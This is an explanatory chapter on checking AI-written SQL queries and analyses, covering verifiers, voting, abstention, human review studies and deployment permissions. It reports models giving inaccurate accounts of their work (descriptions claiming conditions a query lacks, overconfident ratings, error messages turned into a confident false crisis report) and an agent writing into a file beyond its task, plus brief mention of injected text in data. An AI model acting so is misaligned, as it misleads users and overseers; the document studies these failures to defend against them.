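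## Checking a query before its answer is shown

A database can run a wrong query without reporting an error, so catching the mistake takes a separate check. A *verifier* is a procedure that judges whether a query matches the question, without access to the right answer. Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*, tested three verifiers at Google. The simplest is a direct critique, in which a model is given the question, the schema and the query and judges whether the query is correct. All three used Gemini 2.5 Pro in a fresh session, because a model is less likely to be influenced by the reasoning behind a query if that reasoning isn't in its context.

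### Translating the query back into words

The second verifier uses *back-translation*. One model receives only the query and the schema, and writes the question that the query seems to answer. If it also saw the user's question, it might describe what the user wanted instead of what the query does. Another model compares the written question with the user's and scores the match from 1 to 5. The verifier rejects the query if the score is below 4.

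Suppose the shop's query doesn't exclude refunds. Its back-translation might be "What was the total amount of all orders in March 2026?" The owner asked "What did we take in March?", and a model could easily judge the two questions to be the same. If the owner had added "after refunds", the difference would be obvious.

Back-translation can also hide a fault in how a query works. It might turn the query with the unnecessary join into "What was the total amount of paid orders in March?" This is what the owner meant, but the query counts order 1 twice.

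Other systems use variations on this method. *GBV-SQL* (2025) has the model correct the query when the two descriptions disagree. Instead of a second description, *PV-SQL* (2026) uses fixed rules to pick out conditions from the wording of the question, and the software checks that the query contains matching SQL. No such rule could find the refunds, because the owner's question doesn't mention them.

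### Running the query on invented data

The third verifier tests the query on a small invented database. A model receives the question and the schema, makes up a plausible answer, and invents a few rows that would make this answer correct. Software then runs the query on those rows and rejects it if the result differs from the made-up answer. Alrashed and colleagues expected this to work because inventing a few rows with a clear answer is easier for a model than writing a faultless query. Real rows would be less useful because a random sample of a large table might not include any that the question asks about, such as March orders.

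For the shop, the model might invent one paid order for 100 that contains two products. The right answer is 100, but the query with the unnecessary join returns 200, so the check rejects it. The query that stops at midnight on 31 March would pass unless one of the invented orders fell later that day. The check won't catch the missing refund condition if the model also interprets "take" as sales before refunds when it works out the expected total, because the query's result will match that wrong total.

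Invented data may also break the conventions of the real data. For a question about the average height of superheroes, the model recorded missing heights as −1, which distorted the average and led the check to reject the benchmark's reference query.

### Errors caught and false alarms

The test used questions from the Spider, BIRD and KaggleDBQA benchmarks. The verifiers judged the reference queries and those from a strong text-to-SQL system. In the last two rows of the table, a query had to pass every check listed.

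| Check | Wrong queries caught | Right queries rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Direct critique | 22.5% | 6.2% |
| Back-translation | 34.2% | 15.8% |
| Invented data | 40.5% | 16.9% |
| Back-translation and invented data | 59.8% | 30.5% |
| All three | 63.6% | 32.6% |

The combination does better because the checks tend to miss different wrong queries. If back-translation and invented data failed independently, 39% of wrong queries (0.658 × 0.595) would pass both, and the measured figure was 40.2%. False alarms also add up, as does the waiting time, since the three checks take about 8, 41 and 51 seconds.

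Alrashed and colleagues also read some of the wrong queries that had passed both the back-translation and invented-data checks. Some left out a column the user had asked for. Others selected too many rows because of a condition that was too loose, such as one that used "or" instead of "and".

The researchers examined 90 apparent false alarms, in which the invented-data check had rejected a reference query, and found that the reference query or the question was at fault in 63. One faulty BIRD query counts the cities in Orange County, Virginia, by counting rows. This happens to give the right number for Orange County, but the same query would return 36 for Loudoun County, which has 16 cities.

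After adjusting for such faults, the researchers estimate that the invented-data check rejects only about 4.2% of correct queries (99% confidence interval 1.8% to 8.6%) and catches about 59% of wrong ones. They were judging a check they had designed themselves, but other groups' audits of BIRD agree with the direction of the correction.

A check with a low false-alarm rate can still produce mostly false alarms if the system rarely makes mistakes. Suppose a system gets 5% of questions wrong. Of 1,000 queries, 50 are wrong and the check catches about 29 of them, but it also rejects about 40 of the 950 correct ones. More than half of the queries it rejects are correct, and that share grows as the system improves.

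### Declining to answer

When a verifier rejects a query, the system can *abstain*, or decline to answer. The text-to-SQL system in the Google study got 73.0% of questions right when it answered all of them. With all three checks, it answered 59.2% of the questions and got 83.1% of those right.

| Out of 1,000 questions | No checks | All three checks |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 730 | 492 |
| Wrong answers | 270 | 100 |
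| No answer | 0 | 408 |

The checks removed 170 wrong answers and 238 right ones. By the same calculation as for semantic layers, abstaining is worthwhile if a wrong number does more than 1.4 times as much harm as a right one does good. Some of the 238 "right" answers probably matched faulty references, so the true threshold may be lower. A user who gets no answer can also rephrase the question, which they would have no reason to do after getting a wrong number.

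### Checking each step against the data

RADAR, a system Yan and colleagues built to reduce silent errors, checks an agent's work while the analysis is running. The agent has to submit each step in a fixed form that names its inputs and settings. RADAR compares these with what earlier steps found in the data and records how much of each file those steps covered.

Suppose an agent queries a table for rows where `country = 'United States'`, but the column contains only "USA" and "Canada". A database would run the query and return no rows. If an earlier step has listed every distinct value in the column, RADAR rejects the query before it runs and shows the agent the two real values. If the agent has only a preview of the table, "United States" could appear further down, so RADAR skips the check. The check therefore works only on columns with few enough distinct values to list in full.

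RADAR also rejects a join of two longer tables that doesn't specify which rows belong together, the mistake that turned two top-five rankings into 25 rows. When a filter or join returns no rows, RADAR reports the values involved and lets the agent decide whether to revise the query, because "none" can be the right answer.

On the 1,054 tasks used to audit DS-STAR, and with the same model, silent errors fell from 405 to 289. Tasks with no result fell from 84 to 24. The improvement differed greatly between kinds of error:

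| Main cause of silent error | DS-STAR, share of delivered results | RADAR, share of delivered results |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scope or selection of data | 17.6% | 15.6% |
| Wrong transformation of data | 12.4% | 3.7% |
| All silent errors | 41.8% | 28.1% |

Transformation errors fell from about 120 to 38, but scope errors fell only from about 171 to 161, probably because a wrong scope seldom conflicts with the data. The software can flag a filter on "United States" because that value is missing from the column. But a filter on "Canada" is valid even if the user asked about the USA, and so is a query with no country filter. RADAR leaves interpreting the question to the agent.

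RADAR also differs from DS-STAR in how it explores files, so Yan and colleagues switched off its parts one at a time. Removing the checks, along with the feedback and repairs that go with them, raised silent errors from 289 to 377. Removing the initial search for evidence in the files raised them to 409, slightly more than DS-STAR made. The checks evidently need good information about the data.

### Voting among several queries

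Voting picks a query from the largest group of queries that return the same result. It requires no second description and no invented data. *ReToolSQL* (2026) has a model write 16 queries and discards any that fail or return nothing before counting the votes. This also discards correct queries when the right answer is empty, such as when a user asks "Which March orders are still unpaid?" and there are none.

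Voting compares the model's queries only with each other, so it can correct an occasional error but not one that most of the queries share. Suppose each query for the shop's March takings independently has a 70% chance of wrongly including refunds and is otherwise correct. A single query then has a 30% chance of returning the right total of 160, but the chance that most of nine queries return it is only about 10%. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports this effect in small models on hard science questions, where more votes strengthened the wrong answer whenever it was the model's most likely one.

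Strong models gain little from voting among several queries when the question is clear. For the model that Zhu, Choi and colleagues trained, choosing among 16 queries added 0.4 percentage points on fully corrected questions, but 1.6 points when the questions and hints were left uncorrected.

*Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) examined repeated misreadings in more detail, but in coding agents that fix software faults, not in database queries. Four models each attempted 50 tasks five times, and a fix counted as working if it passed the project's own tests. GPT-5 submitted a fix every time, but only 44% passed. On 19 of the 50 tasks, all five of its fixes failed.

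In one task, the astronomy library Astropy was silently converting a certain kind of data, and the right fix was to remove the conversion. In all five runs, Claude 4.5 Sonnet treated the task as adding a warning about a future change while keeping the current behavior. GPT-5 made the same mistake and also failed five times, so a vote among those ten fixes could not have found the right one.

The failed fixes for a task resembled each other far more than fixes for different tasks did. This is rather weak evidence that errors repeat across runs, because two attempts at the same fault usually change the same lines of code. Better evidence is that, for most tasks, a model's five runs either all passed or all failed, which would be very unlikely if errors occurred independently in each run. Some of the consistent failures could still be valid fixes that the tests wrongly rejected.

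Asking the agent to state its understanding of the problem first made almost no difference. GPT-5's success rate went from 44.4% to 46.0%, and Claude's from 65.2% to 64.8%. A model that has misread a task will presumably restate the misreading. Using different models helps in some cases, since only one of the four models failed repeatedly on 16 of the tasks, but all four models failed eight of the tasks in every run.

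Testing queries on invented data can sometimes overturn a wrong vote. *DPC* (Li, Ou and colleagues, 2026) takes one query from each of the two largest groups and has a model invent a small database on which the two queries return different results. The model then answers the question in Python on the same data, and the method selects the query whose result is closer to the Python result.

On 500 BIRD questions, with five queries each from the small model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, voting scored 46.4% and this method scored 47.6%. At least one of the five queries was right for 57.6% of the questions, which is the highest score either method could have reached. Voting chose a wrong query on 56 questions that had a right one. This method chose a right query on about 12 of those, but a wrong one on about 7 of the 232 questions that voting had got right. The gain is small, perhaps because the same model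 writes the Python and can misread the question again.

### Agreement as a measure of confidence

A system can also use the size of the largest group to decide when to abstain. *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (Richardson, 2026) tested how well this and other signals separate right queries from wrong ones. GPT-4o-mini wrote eight queries for each of 800 BIRD questions, and its most frequent query was right 45.1% of the time. Each score in the table is the probability that a signal ranks a randomly chosen right query above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5.

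| Signal | Score |
|---|---|
| The query runs and returns rows | 0.50 |
| Number of queries with the same result | 0.61 |
| Number of identical queries | 0.68 |
| Direct critique by GPT-4o-mini | 0.72 |
| Direct critique by GPT-4o | 0.77 |
| Direct critique by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 combined | 0.82 |

Richardson found that whether a query ran was no indication of whether it was correct. Agreement among the model's repeated attempts helped a little, but it helped less on simple queries than on complicated ones, because on simple queries the attempts often agreed on a wrong answer. A model that reads the query can notice such an error, and two models from different companies noticed partly different errors.

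GPT-4o-mini's confidence ratings were nearly useless for identifying which of its queries were right. After reviewing its queries once, it rated its confidence at 90% or higher for 99% of them, but only 46.8% were right.

Even with the best combination of signals, the system is suitable only for cautious use. It could answer 27% of the questions with 24% of those answers wrong, or 58% with 38% wrong. Agreement alone did not bring the error rate down to 40% at any cutoff. A stronger model writing the queries would improve these results, since more of its answers would be right to begin with.

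A company can train a small verifier on its own questions, which is cheaper, but the verifier may not work on other databases. Richardson's trained verifiers scored 0.77 to 0.80 on databases seen in training and about 0.66 on new ones. *TraceSQL* (2026), a trained verifier that uses 67 features of the question and query, scored 0.64 on new databases.

Some systems set the cutoff with a statistical method designed to cap the error rate. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, tested such a method with 50 queries per question. They chose the cutoff so that, on average, at most 10% of all questions would receive a wrong answer. When two SQL experts judged the answers, the error rates were 20.0% for one model and 17.2% for another.

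The problem lay in how queries were labeled right or wrong, not in the method. The labels came from comparing results on a single benchmark database, where some wrong queries happen to return the right result. A company that wants this kind of guarantee therefore needs test questions whose answers it has checked more carefully.

### Withholding a suspect value

Agents often get numbers from an online data service instead of querying a database directly. A service that fails should return an error code, but some return a wrong number with the code for success. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) reports at least one such fault in 11 of 15 public research services. When a filter's name was slightly wrong, many services ignored the filter and counted all the records, which made one count 691 times too large.

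Nothing in such a reply reveals the fault, but further requests can. For any two conditions A and B, the counts should satisfy

count(A and B) + count(A and not B) = count(A)

The shop has three orders in March, two paid and one with another status. If a service ignores the status filter, it returns 3 for the paid orders, 3 for the orders with other statuses and 3 for the total, so the first two counts don't add up to the third. The software around the model can send the extra requests and compare the counts without using the model.

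Dip and colleagues tested what should happen after a failed check. Agents had to count the catalog records that met two or three conditions, while the service gave faulty replies marked as successful. The results are averages over seven open models.

| What the software did | Wrong answers | Lowest and highest model | Right answers when nothing was faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0% | 32% to 87% | 84.9% |
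| Warned the model | 70.1% | 19% to 87% | 86.3% |
| Warned it and let it say it could not tell | 18.2% | 0% to 59% | 83.5% |
| Withheld the value | 1.7% | 0% to 4% | 84.9% |

With an earlier version of the check, the models' stated confidence fell from 100% to 43% after a warning, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. The models still reported the number, apparently because they interpreted the task as requiring one. Wrong answers fell when the models were also allowed to answer "cannot be determined", and the "FAILED" line had a similar effect in the tests by Sethi and colleagues. Without the check, this permission had almost no effect, and 73.3% of answers were still wrong.

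Newer models varied just as much in how they responded to a warning. It cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of wrong answers from 89.4% to 11.3%, but GPT-5.6 Luna's, from the same company, rose from 59.0% to 63.2%. A company that relies on warnings would therefore have to test every new model. Withholding the value worked about equally well for all three GPT-5.6 models tested, with at most 1.4% of each model's answers wrong.

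Withholding a wrong value still leaves the agent without the right one. When the service was faulty, agents with this protection gave the right answer 2.4% of the time, compared with 16.4% without it, and nearly always said they could not determine the count. The researchers also tried having the software work out the count another way. On new kinds of fault, this gave more right answers than withholding did, but 49 of the repaired counts were wrong and labeled as verified.

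The 1.7% also applies only to faults that the comparison of counts can detect. On six kinds of fault the researchers devised later, wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%. Some of these faults made every count wrong in a consistent way, so the sums still matched.

Missing values can make the check fail even when the database is sound. In SQL, an order with no recorded status matches neither "paid" nor "not paid", so the counts would not add up. The check also covers only the filters that the agent sends. If the agent asks for March orders but omits a filter for refunds, the service's reply is correct for that query and the check finds no error.

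### Intentions the user never stated

All these checks look for a conflict between the query and something the software can examine, such as the wording of the question, the data, or the results of other queries. A total of 200 is consistent with both the question "What did we take in March?" and a table that contains paid and refunded orders. The owner's wish to leave out refunds appears in neither, so a checking model can only guess at it, as the first model did.

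The wording of benchmark questions can also leave unclear which convention the user wants. *Know Your Context Bank* (2026) identifies 84 pairs of BIRD questions whose reference queries follow different conventions, both defensible, and return different results. In 53 of the pairs, the choice is between counting every row and counting each distinct value once. An organization can make that choice in advance and record it, for example in a semantic layer.

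Otherwise, the system has to ask the user. *Probing Ambiguity* (2026) describes a system that runs a query for each plausible reading and shows the user how the results differ. The shop's owner might see "160 without refunded orders, or 200 with them?", which is easier to answer than a general request to clarify the question. *AskWise* (2026) also uses query results to decide when to ask the user. The owner gets this choice only if the system writes queries for both readings. If every query includes refunded orders, they all return 200 and the system has no reason to ask.

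## What people still have to check

When a database adds up the shop's March orders, nobody needs to check the addition. Someone still has to confirm that the total answers the owner's question and rests on sound data:

| What to confirm | For the shop's total of 160 | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the question | "Take" means money kept after refunds | The owner |
| Choice of data | The orders table is the right source, not an old copy | The query, and someone who knows the database |
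| Filters | The query covers paid orders and all of 31 March | The query |
| Soundness of the data | No orders are missing or entered twice | Receipts or bank records |
| Conclusion | Takings fell because of the weather | Evidence from outside the query |

A stated answer needs the same checks, but it comes with no query to read, so the reviewer also has to redo the calculation. On a long table, that means writing a query.

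The conclusion needs its own check because sound methods can lead to different conclusions. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents with opposing personas analyzed the same four research questions and came to opposing conclusions. Reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics read 40 of the analyses, and for 31 of them, most reviewers found no major error of method. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) reports that AI analysts with the same task got different results even without such personas, mostly because of choices that human researchers also make. Review by other AI systems did not remove the differences. Analysts face many such choices when explaining why takings fell, but few when totaling paid orders.

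### Repairing queries known to be wrong

In 2023, Ning and colleagues studied how people find and repair errors in queries written by models. *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024), a later version of that work, describes a test with 26 people at an American university, from beginners in SQL to experienced users. Each had 45 minutes and worked through 22 incorrect queries on average. They repaired 56% of them, and a successful repair took just under two minutes on average. The success rate was 73% for easy queries and 30% for hard ones.

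For some queries, participants had a step-by-step explanation, a diagram or a chatbot. Their success rates with these aids ranged from 53% to 60%, compared with 55% when they edited the SQL without them, and the differences could be due to chance. The chatbot often introduced new errors. Because every query was wrong, the study can't show how often people would notice a wrong query among many correct ones.

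This work is still hard, even with much stronger models. Sullivan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, gave 16 people faulty queries that even database experts would find difficult. Participants had up to 20 minutes per query and could use ChatGPT with GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 for three of the four. With ChatGPT, they finished 32 of 43 attempts, and 23 of those repairs were right. Without it, they finished 5 of 16 attempts and got one right. They typically spent 5.5 minutes understanding the query, 1.3 minutes fixing it and only 1.3 minutes verifying the fix.

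People who could use ChatGPT succeeded in 53% of their attempts to repair queries, while GPT-5.4 working alone repaired 90% to 100% of the same queries. One likely reason is that people seldom gave ChatGPT everything it needed. Only five of 60 prompts about SQL included the whole query, the written requirements and the schema. Some participants deliberately withheld information because they wanted a hint rather than a solution.

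The requirements in this test were written out in full, so a model could compare the query with them. A strong model may well do this better than most people. The shop's owner has an advantage only where the requirements are incomplete, for example when nobody has written down that refunds don't count.

### Noticing that something is wrong

Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, came closer to testing whether people notice errors. They asked 22 analysts at a large software company to review work by OpenAI's Code Interpreter, a tool in which a model writes and runs Python. Eight of the ten analyses contained an error. In one, the program was supposed to count the different products customers had returned, but it counted every returned unit.

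The paper gives no detection rate, but its appendix lists the steps in all 52 reviews. Analysts noticed a possible problem, though not necessarily the actual error, in 28 of the 39 reviews of faulty work (72%). They also suspected a problem in 6 of the 13 reviews of correct work, so a suspicion was far from proof of an error. The 72% would probably be lower in ordinary work, because a practice task had shown these analysts that the tool makes mistakes. Each analyst spent about 40 minutes on an average of 2.4 analyses, or about 17 minutes per analysis, including time to get to know the data.

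A visible query doesn't ensure a careful check, even by people who know SQL. Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, gave 20 such people 12 questions each. Half wrote the SQL by hand, and half used a product that let them read and edit queries written by GPT-4o. The product's users took about 7 minutes per question and got 46% right, while the others took 10.5 minutes and got 64% right. With so few people, the difference in accuracy could be due to chance. It also shrinks to 14 points without one participant, for whom the product kept timing out.

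Just over half of the wrong answers from the group with the model looked plausible and came from queries that ran normally. One question was how many authors are named Adam. Four of the ten people submitted a query with a mistake visible in a single line of SQL. The condition `LIKE '%Adam%'`, in which each `%` stands for any text, also matched authors with the surname Adams, so the query returned 39 instead of 21.

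People's sense of success was a poor guide to whether their answers were right. Among the participants whose spoken comments the researchers could analyze, the four who used the model made positive comments during 23 tasks but got 10 of those tasks wrong. All seven who wrote SQL by hand explored the tables before writing a query, while two of the four with the model mainly checked columns after receiving one. Someone who skips that exploration may read a query correctly and still not know that a better table exists.

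### Reviewers who can't read SQL

A shop owner who doesn't know SQL can't find a missing condition in a query, but may recognize a wrong result if the system shows more than the total. It could list the orders it counted, or show "2 orders counted, 1 refunded order left out". If the query stopped at midnight on 31 March, the lamp would be missing from the list, and the owner might remember selling it.

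*SQLucid* (2024) tested a tool built on this idea. The tool describes a query as a series of steps in plain language, shows the result of each step, and writes a new query when the user edits a description. In the main test, 30 people had ten minutes to answer eight questions with each of three tools. With this tool, they finished 6.6 questions on average and 85% of those answers were right, compared with 67% and 56% for two older tools. People who didn't know SQL got 5.4 of the eight questions right and experts got 5.9, a difference that could be due to chance.

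The result is encouraging because the tool's first query was right for only 48% of the questions, so people must have corrected many of the others. But the test didn't include a group that only read the SQL. The questions also came from Spider, whose small, tidy databases make it easier to see whether a step is right. Even with the best tool, 15% of participants' answers were wrong when they believed they had finished.

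Gu and colleagues' study also suggests that people can find errors without being fluent in code. Analysts who called themselves very comfortable with coding noticed a possible problem in 14 of 18 faulty analyses, and the others noticed one in 14 of 21. These numbers are too small to show whether the two groups really differ. One participant who had never written code noticed a problem by looking through the tables.

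### Explanations in ordinary language

A user who can't read a query often relies on a description of it, which the model usually writes too. The description may give the intended calculation instead of the one the query performs. Suppose the shop's query leaves out the condition on refunds, but the explanation says "This adds up all March orders, excluding refunds." The owner could then reasonably accept the wrong total of 200.

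One prompt that Dutta and Moharir tested made the model summarize its plan before writing SQL. Of 100 queries, 83 ran, but the answer agreed with both the query and the summary in only 67 cases. About 16 queries therefore ran but apparently didn't match the model's description of them. A program made these comparisons, so some of the mismatches may not be real.

Software can avoid this problem by using fixed rules to translate the SQL into words. The description then can't include a refund condition that the query doesn't contain. But it may read awkwardly, and the owner still has to notice that refunds are missing from it.

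Explanations can also make people trust a model too much. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters who saw a model's evidence, reasoning and verdict did worse than unaided raters when the model was wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people adopted a model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Neither study was about database queries, and the second figure comes from low-confidence questions. Still, a reviewer who reads a fluent justification first may judge the query less independently.

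A short list of assumptions seems more useful than an argument that the answer is right. In Gu and colleagues' study, analysts often noticed errors faster when the tool had stated its assumptions, such as its wrong assumption that a column named "2021" held each hotel's rank in that year. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared several aids meant to make people think critically about a model's plan for a piece of writing. People missed the fewest errors with the aid that drew attention to assumptions, and significantly fewer than with the one based on "what if" questions. For the shop, the list might be "refunds excluded, all of 31 March included". The list can only include assumptions that the model identifies.

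### How much work reaches a person

An automatic verifier can reduce the number of queries that people have to review. Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. The verifier catches 64 of the wrong answers, about the same share as Google's three checks caught together, and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 correct ones.

It then flags 64 of the 100 wrong answers and 90 of the 900 correct ones, so a person has to review 154 answers, 90 of them needlessly. Users see the other 846 straight away, and 36 of those are wrong, or about 4%. In general, if a share e of N answers is wrong, and the verifier flags a share c of the wrong answers and a share f of the correct ones, then

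answers to review = N × [ec + (1 − e)f]

wrong answers shown = N × e(1 − c)

The results depend heavily on these assumptions. Each row below changes only what its first column states:

| Assumption | Answers to review | Reviewed needlessly | Wrong answers shown | Share of shown answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 154 | 90 | 36 | 4.3% |
| 5% of answers wrong | 127 | 95 | 18 | 2.1% |
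| 30% of answers wrong | 262 | 70 | 108 | 14.6% |
| Verifier flags 33% of correct answers | 361 | 297 | 36 | 5.6% |
| Verifier catches 59% and flags 4% of correct answers | 95 | 36 | 41 | 4.5% |

Halving the number of wrong answers reduces the reviewer's work by less than a fifth, because most of the flagged answers were correct. The error rate of 30% is at the low end of the estimate for a large company database that nobody has prepared. At that rate, about one in seven of the answers that pass the check is still wrong. The verifier's false alarms affect the workload more than they affect the errors users see. A false-alarm rate of 33% is close to what Google's three checks produced before any correction for faulty reference queries. The last row uses the researchers' corrected estimate for the check with invented data alone.

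Reviewers also miss errors. If they notice errors at the analysts' rate of 72%, they stop 46 of the 64 flagged wrong answers and let 18 through. If they also approve all 90 flagged correct answers, users see 954 answers, of which 54 (5.7%) are wrong. Withholding every flagged answer would give a lower error rate, but users would get 90 fewer correct answers. The calculation assumes that flagged errors are as easy to notice as those in the study.

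Reviewing 154 answers would take about five hours at two minutes each, or 18 hours at seven minutes each. Reviewing all 1,000 would take 33 or 117 hours. The two-minute figure is the time for a successful repair, and the seven-minute figure covers the whole process of getting an answer with a model's help, so neither comes from a study of review alone.

### Choosing what to review

Reviewing every query makes sense for a few important figures, such as those in a tax return. For everyday questions, it could take up most of the time the model saves. Reviewers are also likely to become less attentive when nearly every query is correct. The studies above don't measure this because most or all of their material was faulty.

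Checking a random sample shows how often the system is wrong, but corrects few of the errors. In the example, a sample of 100 from the 846 answers that passed the verifier would contain about four of the 36 wrong ones. From four errors in 100, a company could conclude that the true rate is probably between 1% and 10%. If a particular mistake affects 1% of answers, the sample has a 37% chance of missing it. The sample has to include answers that the verifier passed, because a company that reviews only flagged answers never learns what the verifier misses.

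Approving definitions in advance lets people do much of the checking before anyone asks a question. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 questions use the shop's definition of net revenue. Reviewing those queries at two minutes each would take ten hours, while the bookkeeper might approve the definition in an hour or two. Someone must still confirm that each question is about net revenue and that the dates are right, but this takes less skill than reading SQL. The definition deserves a more thorough review than any single query because 300 answers depend on it.

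A company can combine these policies by approving definitions for its common measures, having someone read every new query behind an important decision, and checking a sample of the rest. When a reviewer finds a mistake in the sample, they can search the stored queries for others with the same fault. An unnecessary join between orders and items, for example, is easy to find this way.

### Silent failures in one deployed system

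Users can also discover failures by reading what a system sends them. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) examined 22 incidents over eight weeks in a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs and had more than 4,000 automatic tests. In every incident, the system failed while all the automatic indicators showed it was working. A person reading the output discovered roughly 70% of these failures, which had lasted between 13 hours and 60 days.

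In one incident, a fault put error messages where the user's notes should have been. The model turned them into a confident report about a crisis at the AI company Hugging Face and sent it as a routine update. Wu later examined 15 of the incidents and found that the system's existing audit could not have fully caught any of them in advance. Checks added afterward would at least partly block 13 from happening again. Wu now spends 30 minutes a week reading the output as an ordinary user would.

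The 70% is the share of discovered failures that people noticed, not the share of all failures. The total leaves out failures that are still silent and those that tests caught before they could become silent incidents. The figure comes from a single system whose owner also ran it and wrote the study. The owner and an AI assistant classified the incidents without an independent check.

The assistant also produced mostly text, in which readers can notice a strange claim or a missing report. A monthly total that is 3% too low is much harder to notice. The study therefore supports having someone read the output regularly, but not relying on users to find wrong numbers.

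### What running code adds to the work

Unlike a model that only states an answer, a model that runs code can delete a table unless someone limits what the code may do. For questions about data, the simplest protection is a database account that can read but not write. Telling the model in the prompt not to change anything is weaker, because it may not follow the instruction.

Wu describes an agent that had more access than it needed. It saved a note about a finished task in a file that happened to control the assistant's behavior. For the next 13 hours, the user got an empty reply to every message. The software now stops the model from writing to such files.

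Permissions should also depend on who is asking. If the model queries the database through an administrator's account, an employee could use it to look up colleagues' salaries. Some databases can limit each user to certain rows, but this can change an answer without warning. If the manager of the North region can see only that region's orders, the query for March takings returns 100 instead of 160. The reply therefore has to specify which orders it covers. Diagnostic tools in Wu's system similarly returned nothing when the operating system denied them access, and the software recorded this as normal.

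A faulty query can waste computing resources as well as return a wrong result. If it joins two tables of a million rows each and leaves out the matching condition, the database has to produce a trillion rows. Limits on running time and on the amount of data a query may read prevent most of this waste, and are especially important when a cloud provider charges by use. If a limit cuts a result short, the software must notify both the model and the user, or the model may present a partial total as the full one.

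Python needs stricter limits than SQL because a Python program may be able to open files, read passwords or send data over the internet. Companies can run it in an isolated environment that contains only the data needed to answer the question and has no network access. Text inside the data, such as a customer's comment, can also mislead the model into doing something the user didn't ask for. Isolation and narrow permissions limit the damage if that happens.

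Someone has to decide what the *trace*, the stored record behind an answer, should contain. Dutta and Moharir recommend keeping the tables, filters and joins, the model's assumptions, the query itself and the link between its result and the final reply. They also note that rerunning a query reproduces the result only on the same version of the data. Suppose the customer who bought the kettle and teapot gets a refund in April. The query for March takings then returns 60 instead of 160, and without a copy of the earlier data or a record of the change, a reviewer can't tell whether the first answer was right. Such copies can contain personal information, so they need the same access rules as the database and a deletion date.
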